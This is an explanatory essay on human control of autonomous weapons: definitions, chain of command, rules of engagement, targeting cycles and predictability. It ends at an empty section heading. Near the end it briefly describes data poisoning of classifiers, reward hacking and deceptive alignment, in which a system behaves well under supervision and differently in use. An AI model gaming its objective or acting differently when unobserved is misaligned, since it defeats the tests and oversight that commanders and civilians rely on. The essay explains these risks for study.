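# Human control and commander responsibility over autonomous weapons

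## Autonomous weapons and the military chain of command

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human involvement after a person launches it or switches it on. Armed forces have used some kinds since the early 1980s, chiefly to shoot down missiles at close range, and image recognition on small computers now lets them build others that search for vehicles over land. They use these weapons within a chain of command, the line of authority from a government down to the soldiers in contact with the enemy, in which somebody answers for each use of force. Autonomous weapons strain that arrangement because they select their targets after the commander has decided to use them, and circumstances can change in between.

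Suppose the commander of a battlegroup, a force of several hundred soldiers, learns at noon that enemy tanks are gathering in a wood across a river. She launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle before it dives, and sets it to start searching at one o'clock, when she expects the tanks to move. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office behind the current US policy on such weapons, described a very similar munition to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. That munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier trained on one model of tank. It destroys only what matches, and nobody can recall it.

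By one o'clock, the commander's own infantry have captured two of the tanks and are standing on them, and a line of civilian cars has stopped at the edge of the wood. The munition has a classifier that recognizes tanks, but it can't detect either change. It could unintentionally kill the soldiers or civilians while working exactly as its makers specified.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

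The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and field these weapons. The definition covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To select here means to identify the particular target or group of targets for attack. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which also select and engage targets by themselves but let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

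A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already selected. It can still independently track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

The classification depends heavily on what counts as a "specific group". A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft qualifies, but a type of target does not, even a single model of tank. The munition over the wood therefore counts as autonomous, because its operator gave it a model of tank to look for. The same munition could have counted as semi-autonomous if she had picked out one formation and timed the launch so that those tanks would very probably be the only ones in view when the seeker turned on. Inspecting the hardware alone is not always enough to classify a weapon, because the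 classification also depends on how the weapon is used.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. Its central definition has hardly changed in a decade. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that officials had dropped "human" before "operator" since the 2012 version, but had defined an operator as a person. The wording may still change, because in June 2026 the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

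The usual definition outside the United States is similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a stored target profile. States negotiating at the United Nations agreed on the basic elements of a definition only in September 2026.

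### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion treats the "loop" more simply, as the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack a target until that person has chosen it. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the seeker onto one vehicle, fires, and can then take cover while the missile guides itself. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. Horowitz told Schneider that when more missiles arrive than a crew can handle, an operator can in effect switch on the algorithm, which then finds and hits them.

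*Out of the loop* means that nobody can intervene after launch. The usual example is a weapon that homes in on radar, but not all such weapons are classed as autonomous. Horowitz described a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar at some place, judges it a lawful target and fires a missile. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, all without human supervision. Horowitz still classed this missile as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area and dives at a radar that starts transmitting there, fits the autonomous class better because its operator need not know of any particular radar beforehand. No human controls either weapon in its last minutes. They differ in how much a person knew and decided earlier, which the loop classification does not take into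 account.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, and that how involved the human appears depends on where one starts tracking the process. If one starts when the weapon is already in the air, no human appears to be involved. Starting earlier brings in the people who designed the weapon, gave it a mission and chose the time and place. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force department's chief officer for responsible AI, who likewise says that it "depends upon where we draw the loop".

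This seems right as an account of how attacks come about, but Deveraux's further conclusion that humans are always in control of these weapons is harder to accept. By his reasoning, whoever lays a minefield is still in control of it ten years later. The commander at the river chose the time, the place and the kind of target, and her choices still govern what the munition will do at one o'clock, but she can no longer change them. A definition of control that doesn't account for this is not much use to an officer deciding whether to launch.

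Officials also use the phrase "human in the loop" flexibly. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which it has not published but Bloomberg has reviewed. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", with a human who initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Asked to comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing present systems, so the statement does not strictly contradict the doctrine's account of future ones. However, the Pentagon could give the same assurance about those future systems, provided that a human makes the critical decisions early enough.

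On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three Ukrainian civilians. Investigators found an Nvidia computer and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna for a link to an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. The New York Times, whose investigation Outlook India summarised, reported that human operators had directed the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had then picked out a specific target there, apparently the propane tanks. The two accounts are compatible, but both rest largely on wreckage examined in a country at war with Russia, and neither can establish what the operators intended. If the Times is right, a person chose to send an armed drone at a petrol station,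 so calling the drone autonomous does not settle who is to blame.

### Command and control

Soldiers usually say "command and control" together, but the two terms mean different things, and autonomy affects them differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five elements of command in Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower, and in Australian usage it means authority over part of what other organisations do and concerns how orders are carried out.

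American doctrine distinguishes command from control a little differently. In *Clearing the Fog and Friction of Command and Control* (2023), US Air Force colonel Frederick Coleman summarizes command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. A commander may also control, but exercising control does not give someone command. An air controller who directs fighters towards a threat uses a commander's authority without possessing it, and Coleman allows that a system can also carry out control on a commander's behalf. Control in the broad sense that matters for weapons includes every means by which a commander directs, limits and corrects what forces do, from a boundary drawn on a map to a radio call to cease fire.

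At one o'clock the officer at the river is still in command. She has authority over her battlegroup and responsibility for what it does, and her superiors will expect her to account for the result. But her only control over the munition is what she exercised in advance. Officers can normally intervene in what they answer for, and the argument about autonomous weapons is largely about what should happen when they cannot. One proposed answer is "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much people must understand and influence each use of force. Hepworth and colleagues think this standard ties the human too closely to the machine, and would replace it with "meaningful human command".

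### From government to combat team

Military writers divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, governments decide whether to fight and for what. At the operational level, senior headquarters turn those aims into campaigns, and at the tactical level, units fight. Coleman gives American examples: Congress authorises the use of force, a regional command orders an operation, and a controller on the ground clears an aircraft to drop its bomb. All of these are acts of command and control, and each one narrows the choices left to the people below.

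In British and Commonwealth armies, the chain of command for a land operation runs roughly as follows. The sizes are approximate because armies differ and commanders add or remove units to suit the task.

| Level of war | Headquarters or unit | Usual commander | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Government, defence ministry and chiefs of staff | Head of government, through the defence minister and chief of defence | All the armed forces |
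| Operational | Joint headquarters | Lieutenant general or equivalent | All land, sea and air forces on the operation, from hundreds to tens of thousands |
| Tactical | Division | Major general | 10,000–20,000 |
| Tactical | Brigade | Brigadier | 3,000–5,000 |
| Tactical | Battlegroup | Lieutenant colonel | 500–1,000 |
| Tactical | Combat team | Major | 100–200 |

A battlegroup is an infantry battalion or a tank regiment that has exchanged some of its companies for others, so that it combines infantry, armour, engineers and artillery observers. A combat team is the same mixture at company size. It is divided into platoons of about thirty soldiers.

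People along this chain know different things, and higher rank does not reliably mean knowing more. In the case at the river, the major whose combat team captured the two tanks knows about them at once. The civilian cars may appear first on a surveillance feed at brigade or division. The lieutenant colonel who launched the munition may learn about the captured tanks and the cars late or not at all. The same delays occur with artillery, but a battery that has not yet fired can hold its fire when the news arrives.

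Armies have long dealt with late and patchy information by letting the person on the spot decide. Under this approach, known as mission command, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to choose how. The idea goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command, though Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how Western armies practise it. Mission command rests on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The superior also sets limits and a tolerable level of risk, then monitors progress. If the plan stops making sense, a subordinate who knows the purpose can depart from the plan and still serve that purpose. For example, a platoon commander ordered to destroy the tanks in a wood would not need a new order to hold fire on finding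 friendly infantry sitting on them.

Delegation of this kind depends on the subordinate's resources as well as on trust. Coleman recounts an experiment in 2019 and 2020 in which the US air headquarters for the Middle East let its task force in Afghanistan plan its own daily air operations. By his account, this went well while the task force had its own fighters, tankers and reconnaissance aircraft, a capable planning staff and an almost uncontested sky. When aircraft and staff were moved elsewhere because of tension with Iran, the arrangement stopped being efficient or effective. He infers that such orders lose their value as a subordinate comes to depend on outside support. This is one officer's interpretation of one theatre with favourable conditions, but it fits the general principle that authority is of little use at a level of command that lacks the means and information to exercise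 it.

### Three rules of humanitarian law

Everyone in the chain of command who plans, orders or carries out an attack must follow international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever weapon they use. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

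*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An enemy tank is a military objective, and the cars beside the wood are not. The rule does not cover the attacker's own infantry on the captured tanks, because it exists to protect civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the commander knew or should have known before the attack, and it requires a judgement about the target's value at that moment. Destroying the tanks might justify some risk to the people in the cars if an enemy assault is imminent, but much less if the crews have already fled.

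*Precautions* are the practical duties that put the other two rules into effect. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Horowitz illustrated the difficulty to Schneider with the older anti-radar missile, whose target might be on top of a school or a hospital, with no one to notice after launch. With the munition over the wood, the commander might well notice at half past twelve that the cars had stopped there and realize that she might have to call off the attack, but she would have no means of doing so.

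## How commanders limit and direct force through orders

The commander at the river set limits on her munition before launch and could not add any afterwards. If she had sent human gunners or pilots instead, her first orders would still have determined most of what they could do, but she could have changed those orders until they fired. Armies have developed ways to set limits in advance and to change orders during an operation. Some take months to prepare, while others are two words over a radio.

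### Why commanders need foreseeable effects

Commanders rarely use artillery, bombs or missiles in isolation. Shelling a wood at one o'clock helps an infantry company that plans to enter it at five past, but could kill the company's soldiers if they arrive early. The U.S. Marine Corps' *TTP for Fire Support for the Combined Arms Commander*, a handbook for brigade and battalion commanders, makes them personally responsible for coordinating fire with movement: "Maneuver and fires must be synchronized and orchestrated by the combined arms commander". To do that, a commander has to know roughly when the fire will start and stop, and how far from the target it is still dangerous.

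Planners also have to choose a weapon and a quantity of ammunition for each target, which requires knowing what the weapon usually does. The U.S. Army field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) describes the art of targeting as creating the desired effects with "the least risk and expenditure of time and resources". A battery that fires forty shells when ten would have been enough may have none left for the next target.

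The third reason is that a commander must judge before an attack whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and nobody can estimate the harm from a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. Commanders don't need to predict those effects with certainty. Shells scatter, but gunners know roughly by how much, so they can aim a suitable distance from a village or their own infantry.

### Why orders must be open to change

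The same Army manual states, "Targets are continuously refined or adjusted as an operation unfolds." Plans change mainly because the enemy reacts. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) rejects much of the usual case for letting subordinates decide, but accepts its premise that opponents adapt and so make every plan provisional. A Marine Corps manual on supporting infantry with fire, *MCTP 3-10F*, likewise calls for "fast, flexible, and decisive action" in conditions of friction and rapid change.

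The British attack on Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982 shows the danger when commanders cannot follow events. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, write that British planners underestimated the Argentine defenders and that poor communications made it hard for the British to judge their progress. The British won but suffered heavy losses, including their battalion commander.

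Planning an attack so that its effects are foreseeable can make the orders harder to change. When a staff ties artillery closely to an infantry assault, for example, a late change affects more people, and it is more likely that one of them won't hear of it. Commanders therefore leave some limits in place for a whole campaign and make others easy to change within minutes.

### Intent and rules of engagement

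An operation order gives subordinates a mission and the commander's intent. The intent, which only the commander or a superior can change, sets the purpose and end state but leaves much of the method open.

Commanders check that subordinates have understood their orders. In what the US Army calls a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent, and outline how they will carry out their tasks. In a back-brief they explain their plan in detail, including routes, timings and risks. At either meeting the superior can correct misunderstandings before anyone moves. Madison and colleagues connect the lack of such face-to-face briefings with an incident at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. Their account of the confused battle is only a few lines long and doesn't show how much difference a briefing would have made.

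Even a well-briefed subordinate may not do what the superior would have done. Hill and Niemi argue that officers who receive the same intent will act differently because they vary widely in how well they understand a situation. These differences can be useful when nobody knows what will work, but they are dangerous when one bad decision could kill civilians or widen a war. Commanders therefore add limits that don't depend on how each subordinate interprets the intent.

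Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. They might let a combat team fire at any enemy tank it identifies but require approval from battlegroup before it shells a building. The rules reflect policy as well as law, so they are often stricter than the law requires. In NATO operations, member governments approve the rules through the alliance's council. A commander in the field can usually tighten them but must ask higher authority to loosen them. Military lawyers review the rules and update them as the operation changes.

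The soldier judges whether a particular vehicle or person falls under the rules of engagement. The rules also allow self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as inherent in all such rules. Further instructions can determine whether a unit may fire to defend others.

### Target lists, the targeting cycle and civilian-harm estimates

Rules of engagement deal mostly with kinds of targets and circumstances, while target lists name specific targets. According to the U.S. Army, a no-strike list contains objects and entities protected by the law of war, other international law, the rules of engagement or "other considerations". A restricted target list contains valid targets with conditions, such as a ban on daytime strikes or a requirement to use a particular weapon. The joint force commander, who leads all the land, sea and air forces on an operation, issues both lists.

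In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), a since-replaced edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that policy alone may put something on a no-strike list, so an attack on a listed entity doesn't always break the law. The authority that listed a bridge to preserve it for later use can therefore remove it from the list, but no commander can waive the protection that the law gives a hospital. Most objects in a war zone appear on neither list, and soldiers still have to judge whether they may attack those.

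Before a planned target reaches the unit that will attack it, it goes through the targeting cycle. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes NATO's version in detail (*Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, 2018). The alliance's council first sets political aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. The cycle itself then has six phases:

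1. The joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence on them, review their legality and rank them.
3. Staff match each target with a weapon or another means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to land, sea, air or special forces.
5. The assigned force plans its mission in detail and carries it out.
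6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

The phases overlap in practice, and staff often return to earlier ones. In the second phase, a board that includes legal and political advisers discusses each target before the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. The American joint cycle has much the same six phases, though the Pentagon has not published the revision it approved in April 2026.

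The full targeting process takes time. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant. Studying a whole system of targets can take many months, and starting while the country concerned is still at peace is politically sensitive. If war starts before this work is done, a force may run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and then have to react to targets as they appear.

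Armies therefore also have a faster targeting process. The U.S. Army calls work on planned targets *deliberate targeting*. Some of these targets have a set time of attack, while others are "on call", meaning the staff have planned the action but not its timing. The faster process, *dynamic targeting*, deals with targets that staff identify too late for the plan or did not expect, such as tanks that gather in a wood. According to the manual, developing a target takes weeks to months in joint headquarters, but potentially minutes to hours at the tactical level. Staff must then answer much the same questions with fewer people and less time.

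The civilian-harm estimate, which soldiers usually call a collateral damage estimate, depends on the weapon, the aim point and what stands nearby. Ekelhof stresses that it is not certain. Military staff may choose a smaller bomb or another hour because of it, and the commander uses it to judge proportionality. When staff estimate the harm from a night strike on an office, they assume that the workers have gone home. If the workers are still there, the staff have to redo the estimate or someone has to stop the attack.

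### Control measures and weapons control statuses

Control measures are boundaries, time limits and restrictions on fire that coordinate forces and keep them from hitting the wrong people. A no-fire area around a refugee camp, for instance, forbids fire into the camp unless the headquarters that set the area approves a particular mission or troops need to defend themselves. Other measures permit fire, such as a line beyond which artillery may fire without first asking the infantry, because no friendly troops should be there. A control measure fixes the place and sometimes the time, but leaves the choice of targets within those limits to the unit. The headquarters that drew a line can move it, but any unit that hasn't been told of the change may still fire according to the old line.

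Air defenders may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, so they need something quicker. Their commanders use three weapons control statuses, which the Army Study Guide, an unofficial training website, reproduces from a US Army task. Under *weapons hold*, crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, they fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.

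A crew on weapons free may fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify, but a crew on weapons tight may do so only if the aircraft attacks them. In setting the status, the commander chooses whether to risk shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting an enemy one through. Weapons free makes sense when enemy bombers are approaching and no friendly aircraft are up, but becomes dangerous as soon as friendly aircraft return. The crew still has to identify the aircraft, although separate orders define what counts as hostile. The air defence commander for the area normally sets the status and can change it with a short radio message, and commanders further down can usually impose a stricter one.

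### Release authority and amending orders

Release authority is the level of command that may approve the use of a given weapon. U.S. Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targeting and acceptable risk, and lets them delegate or withhold approval. Some targets, including enemy leaders, places with a high risk to civilians, and plants that make weapons of mass destruction, may need approval from the joint force commander or higher. The doctrine recommends that commanders settle the criteria for such targets before combat starts. Whoever holds release authority can still refuse or attach conditions.

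Hill and Niemi describe when a decision should move up or down the chain of command. Strategic risk and difficult problems favour a higher level, as does a small number of operations, because senior officers can then give each one their attention. The need for fast decisions, poor communications and local knowledge that is hard to pass on favour a lower level. Hill and Niemi want the person who best understands the situation to decide, provided that person can do so in time to matter. This is sensible but often hard to apply. In the case at the river, the people who knew about the captured tanks and those who could see the cars were at different levels, and neither group had launched the munition.

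When circumstances change, a headquarters usually issues a fragmentary order, which contains only the changes and leaves the rest of the original order in force. US targeting officers use these to publish changes to approved target lists. The headquarters that gave the original order, or one above it, can amend it. In an emergency, a commander changes it by voice. Both methods depend on communications, which Coleman notes are necessary for control.

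### An artillery mission

Suppose the commander at the river has a battery of guns instead of the loitering munition. An artillery observer travels with the combat team nearest the wood, and the guns are several kilometres behind. An older U.S. Marine Corps manual describes the observer as the "eyes" of the guns and the fire direction centre, which calculates how to aim them, as the "brain". The times below are invented, but the sequence is typical.

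| Time | What happens | What the person can foresee | What the person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The observer sees tanks in the wood and asks for fire | How close the shells will fall to the road, which is empty | The choice of target, or whether to ask at all |
| 12:02 | The major commanding the combat team agrees | Where the major's own platoons will be when the shells land | The platoons' movements |
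| 12:04 | The artillery officer at battlegroup checks the map | Danger to a patrol from another combat team | The timing: the officer delays the mission until the patrol has moved |
| 12:07 | Brigade staff check aircraft routes, ammunition and the civilian-harm estimate, and the officer with release authority approves | Likely harm at a farm north of the wood | The aim point, which the officer moves south, and the number of shells |
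| 12:09 | The fire direction centre calculates the aim and tells the observer how the battery will fire | The time of flight and the spread of the shells | An error in the map reference |
| 12:11 | One gun fires a ranging shot, and the observer watches it land | How far the real effect differs from the calculation: 200 metres short | The aim of the guns |
| 12:12 | Civilian cars stop beside the wood, and the observer calls "check firing" | Civilians within the spread of the next shells | Everything that the guns have not yet fired |

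The gunners stop and the observer ends the mission, as the law also requires if the harm to the people in the cars would be excessive. The gunners can't carry on with their last instructions. According to *Fire Commands and Firing Reports*, a chapter from an older US gunnery manual, each new command to the guns includes the barrel's elevation, but other details only if they have changed. The elevation allows the crew to load and fire.

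If the cars had arrived half a minute later, the shells might already have been in the air, and nobody could have called them back. With guns, the period when nobody can correct the attack lasts roughly as long as the shells' flight, often less than a minute, compared with the hour it lasted with the munition.

The checks took twelve minutes, in which the tanks could have driven away. Armies often shorten the process by letting the observer send the request straight to the gun crew while officers at battlegroup and brigade listen on the radio and speak only if they object. This is much faster, but when an officer says nothing, the gun crew can no longer tell whether he has checked the map and found no problem or has not been listening.

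### Control spread across the process

At least six people shaped this attack before the main salvo, and the gunners who would have fired it probably knew less about the wood than any of them. Ekelhof argues that modern targeting generally works this way, and that the debate about autonomous weapons wrongly concentrates on the moment of firing. She estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting.

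*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves by satellite. Officers at a higher headquarters have already approved the target. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended weapons and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot then flies within range and releases the bombs when the aircraft's computer suggests. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law at any point.

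Article 36, a British campaign group, holds that a person who simply presses a button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. The pilot of a manned aircraft might fail that test. Ekelhof acknowledges in an ICRC post that one could also argue the pilot does exercise control, because the pilot expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. But she thinks it is more useful to ask how the whole military organisation keeps control over important decisions, many of which people make before anyone chooses a weapon. She calls this *distributed control*.

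If she is right, a weapon that selects its own target at the end of a careful process can still be under human control. Roorda (2015) had already argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that armed forces could lawfully use such weapons in many situations, as long as they followed steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

Ekelhof's account of how Western forces plan attacks is convincing. It also explains why a general promise of human control leaves much undecided. According to Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, British doctrine on unmanned aircraft requires humans to keep control over autonomous weapons, but people can exercise control at many stages. Ekelhof's example favours her account, though, because the target is a building that officers approved in advance. She says that a pilot's role may be very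 different in dynamic targeting, and she leaves out self-defence because it involves no elaborate targeting process. Many of the autonomous weapons already in service, such as the guns that protect warships from missiles, are for self-defence.

The main reply is that people need to control each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with bringing this requirement to the centre of the debate. Planners work from forecasts, and a late human check can catch what they missed. In the artillery mission, everyone who approved the request did so correctly on the information they had. The road was empty when the observer asked for fire, and more care at brigade would not have revealed cars that had not yet arrived. Only someone who was still watching and could still reach the guns was able to prevent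 the harm.

In NATO's 2016 doctrine, Italy recorded its view that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during the mission. A planned target could then be identified earlier, which is reasonable for a bunker but much less so for a column of vehicles.

Late checks also fail when the people making them share the original mistake. This happened in 2015, when American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame inadequate intelligence and poor communication, and add that the forces did not follow the rules of engagement correctly or positively identify the target before striking.

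This is also a problem for distributed control, because several checks protect civilians better than one only if the people making them have different information. The observer, the battlegroup and the brigade each knew something that the others didn't. The F-16 pilot had only the information supplied at earlier stages, so if the intelligence staff had mistaken a school for the compound, the pilot would very probably have bombed the school.

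A late check is therefore most useful when the target or the people around it can move, and when the person checking has fresh information and can still act on it. Ekelhof would keep meaningful human control as a threshold for acceptable conduct, but apply it to the whole process. For a weapon like the munition over the wood, that threshold would have to limit the time between a person's last look at the target and impact, but her post gives no figure.

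## Predictability: what a commander can know before launch

When the commander at the river launches her munition at noon, she has to forecast how it will respond to a tank, a tractor or a bus, and which of these it will find beside the wood an hour later. Engineers can help a good deal with the first forecast, because they can test the munition thousands of times, but they can't tell her who will be on the road at one o'clock.

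### Reliability, predictability and understandability

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) describes reliability and similar engineering terms as the traditional standard for weaponry. Reliability is how often a weapon performs its specified function under stated conditions. Those conditions matter as much as the number, because a classifier's 95 per cent detection rate for tanks in clear daylight does not establish how well it will detect them in fog.

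*Technical predictability* is the degree to which a weapon will behave in use as it did in tests. An unreliable weapon can be predictable. If a munition always misses tanks under camouflage netting, a commander who knows this can use a different weapon. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) defends the legality of autonomous weapons partly on this ground, and argues that a reliable weapon's mistakes are fairly predictable too. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of a heavy vehicle, and may attack construction or farm machinery by mistake. A commander who knows this can check whether there is a building site nearby.

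*Operational predictability* is how well anyone can foresee what the weapon will do in a particular situation. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, its operators can't know exactly what it will do because they don't know what the tunnels contain. He thinks every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree in this way, even when nothing fails. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, likewise apply the term "predictability problem" to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. A commander may be appalled when a munition correctly identifies an enemy tank but the tank is parked against the wall of a school.

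*Understandability* is the degree to which people can say why a weapon behaves as it does. Knowing the reasons helps them predict, before launch, how it will behave in cases they haven't tested. Modern image classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and engineers can't easily tell from those values why a classifier gave a particular answer. If engineers know that a classifier relies heavily on the gun barrel to recognize tanks, they can expect trouble with a tank whose barrel is behind a tree. If they have only its scores, they know only how it did on the images they tried. The soldiers who use it may know even less. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research for diplomats, points out that predictability and understandability depend partly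 on how well the user understands the system and partly on the surroundings.

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post written after a US Cyber Command legal conference, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In principle it could. Soldiers trust explosive-detection dogs that perform well, without knowing exactly what the dogs smell. But the case for an unexplained weapon then rests almost entirely on its test record.

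The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that such a ban would be hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. They would weigh it together with the likely harm, so a very unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might be acceptable. Another difficulty is that operational predictability depends on where the weapon is used. The same munition could be predictable enough over an empty training area but far too unpredictable over a town. The Red Cross wording allows for this by covering weapons "designed or used" in such a way, but a ban on use requires someone to judge each use.

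### Why a tested weapon can still surprise its users

A classifier learns what a tank looks like from labelled images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly test it. They split one collection of images at random, train the classifier on part of it and test it on the rest. The test images come from the same cameras, seasons and places as the training images, so a high score is little evidence that the classifier will work on a battlefield that looks different.

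Even good training data goes out of date. Colijn and Podar mention uniforms that change during a war. Wood notes that both armies in Ukraine have run short of equipment and used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. A classifier trained on pre-war images might still recognize a civilian van correctly, but the van might now be carrying enemy infantry.

Testing reveals some of these errors, and soldiers can then watch for them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a camera that mistakes trees for civilians. In its other example, an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. That error never appeared in testing, so soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

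The enemy also tries to make the weapon fail. Laboratory researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it with high confidence. This result doesn't carry over directly to the battlefield, because an enemy usually can't alter the pixels inside a munition's seeker and has to use paint, netting, decoys or heat sources. But it does show that a classifier can fail on an image that wouldn't fool a person, and there are far too many possible alterations to test them all. Blanchard and colleagues also list data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data that a model learns from. Deception differs from bad weather because the enemy will repeat a trick that works.

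Weapons that behave well alone may behave differently together. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, both among the parts of one system and between separate systems, can create feedback loops. They think machine learning may make these more likely. Suppose an army launches twenty munitions that each attack the hottest vehicle in view. One hits a truck and sets it on fire. The burning truck is now the hottest vehicle in view, so several more munitions dive on it while people are trying to pull out the driver. None of the munitions has malfunctioned, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Backup systems are only a partial remedy, since Spazian and colleagues found that they can add complexity or make human oversight less effective. An army can rehearse with its own munitions, at some expense, but those rehearsals can't include the enemy's.

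Software may also change after the army has approved a weapon. An update might improve recognition of one tank and worsen it for another. Strictly speaking, the test results apply only to the version tested. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to vouch for, since each copy could come to behave differently from the tested version and from other copies. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such learning can improve performance and help a weapon adjust to changing conditions, but say it makes the weapon less predictable overall. An army can avoid this by freezing the software, but then the classifier becomes outdated as uniforms, vehicles and tactics change. Retraining at a base and testing each new version before release is a reasonable compromise, though it is slow when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

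Finally, the people who build a weapon can specify its goal badly. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without achieving what they wanted. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is meant to suppress the enemy by reducing the sound of gunfire, but attacks building sites and fireworks because they are loud too. A competent developer would probably catch such a crude mistake.

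The munition over the wood has a more ordinary version of the same fault. Its makers defined its target as one model of tank, regardless of which side is using it, so even a perfect classifier would identify the two that the commander's infantry captured as targets.

Colijn and Podar also include *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves as intended under supervision and differently in use. This would be a very serious problem for testing, because trials would measure only how the system behaves in trials. The worry applies much more naturally to a general-purpose system that makes its own plans than to a small image classifier. Their example is again made up.

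### What a clean test record proves

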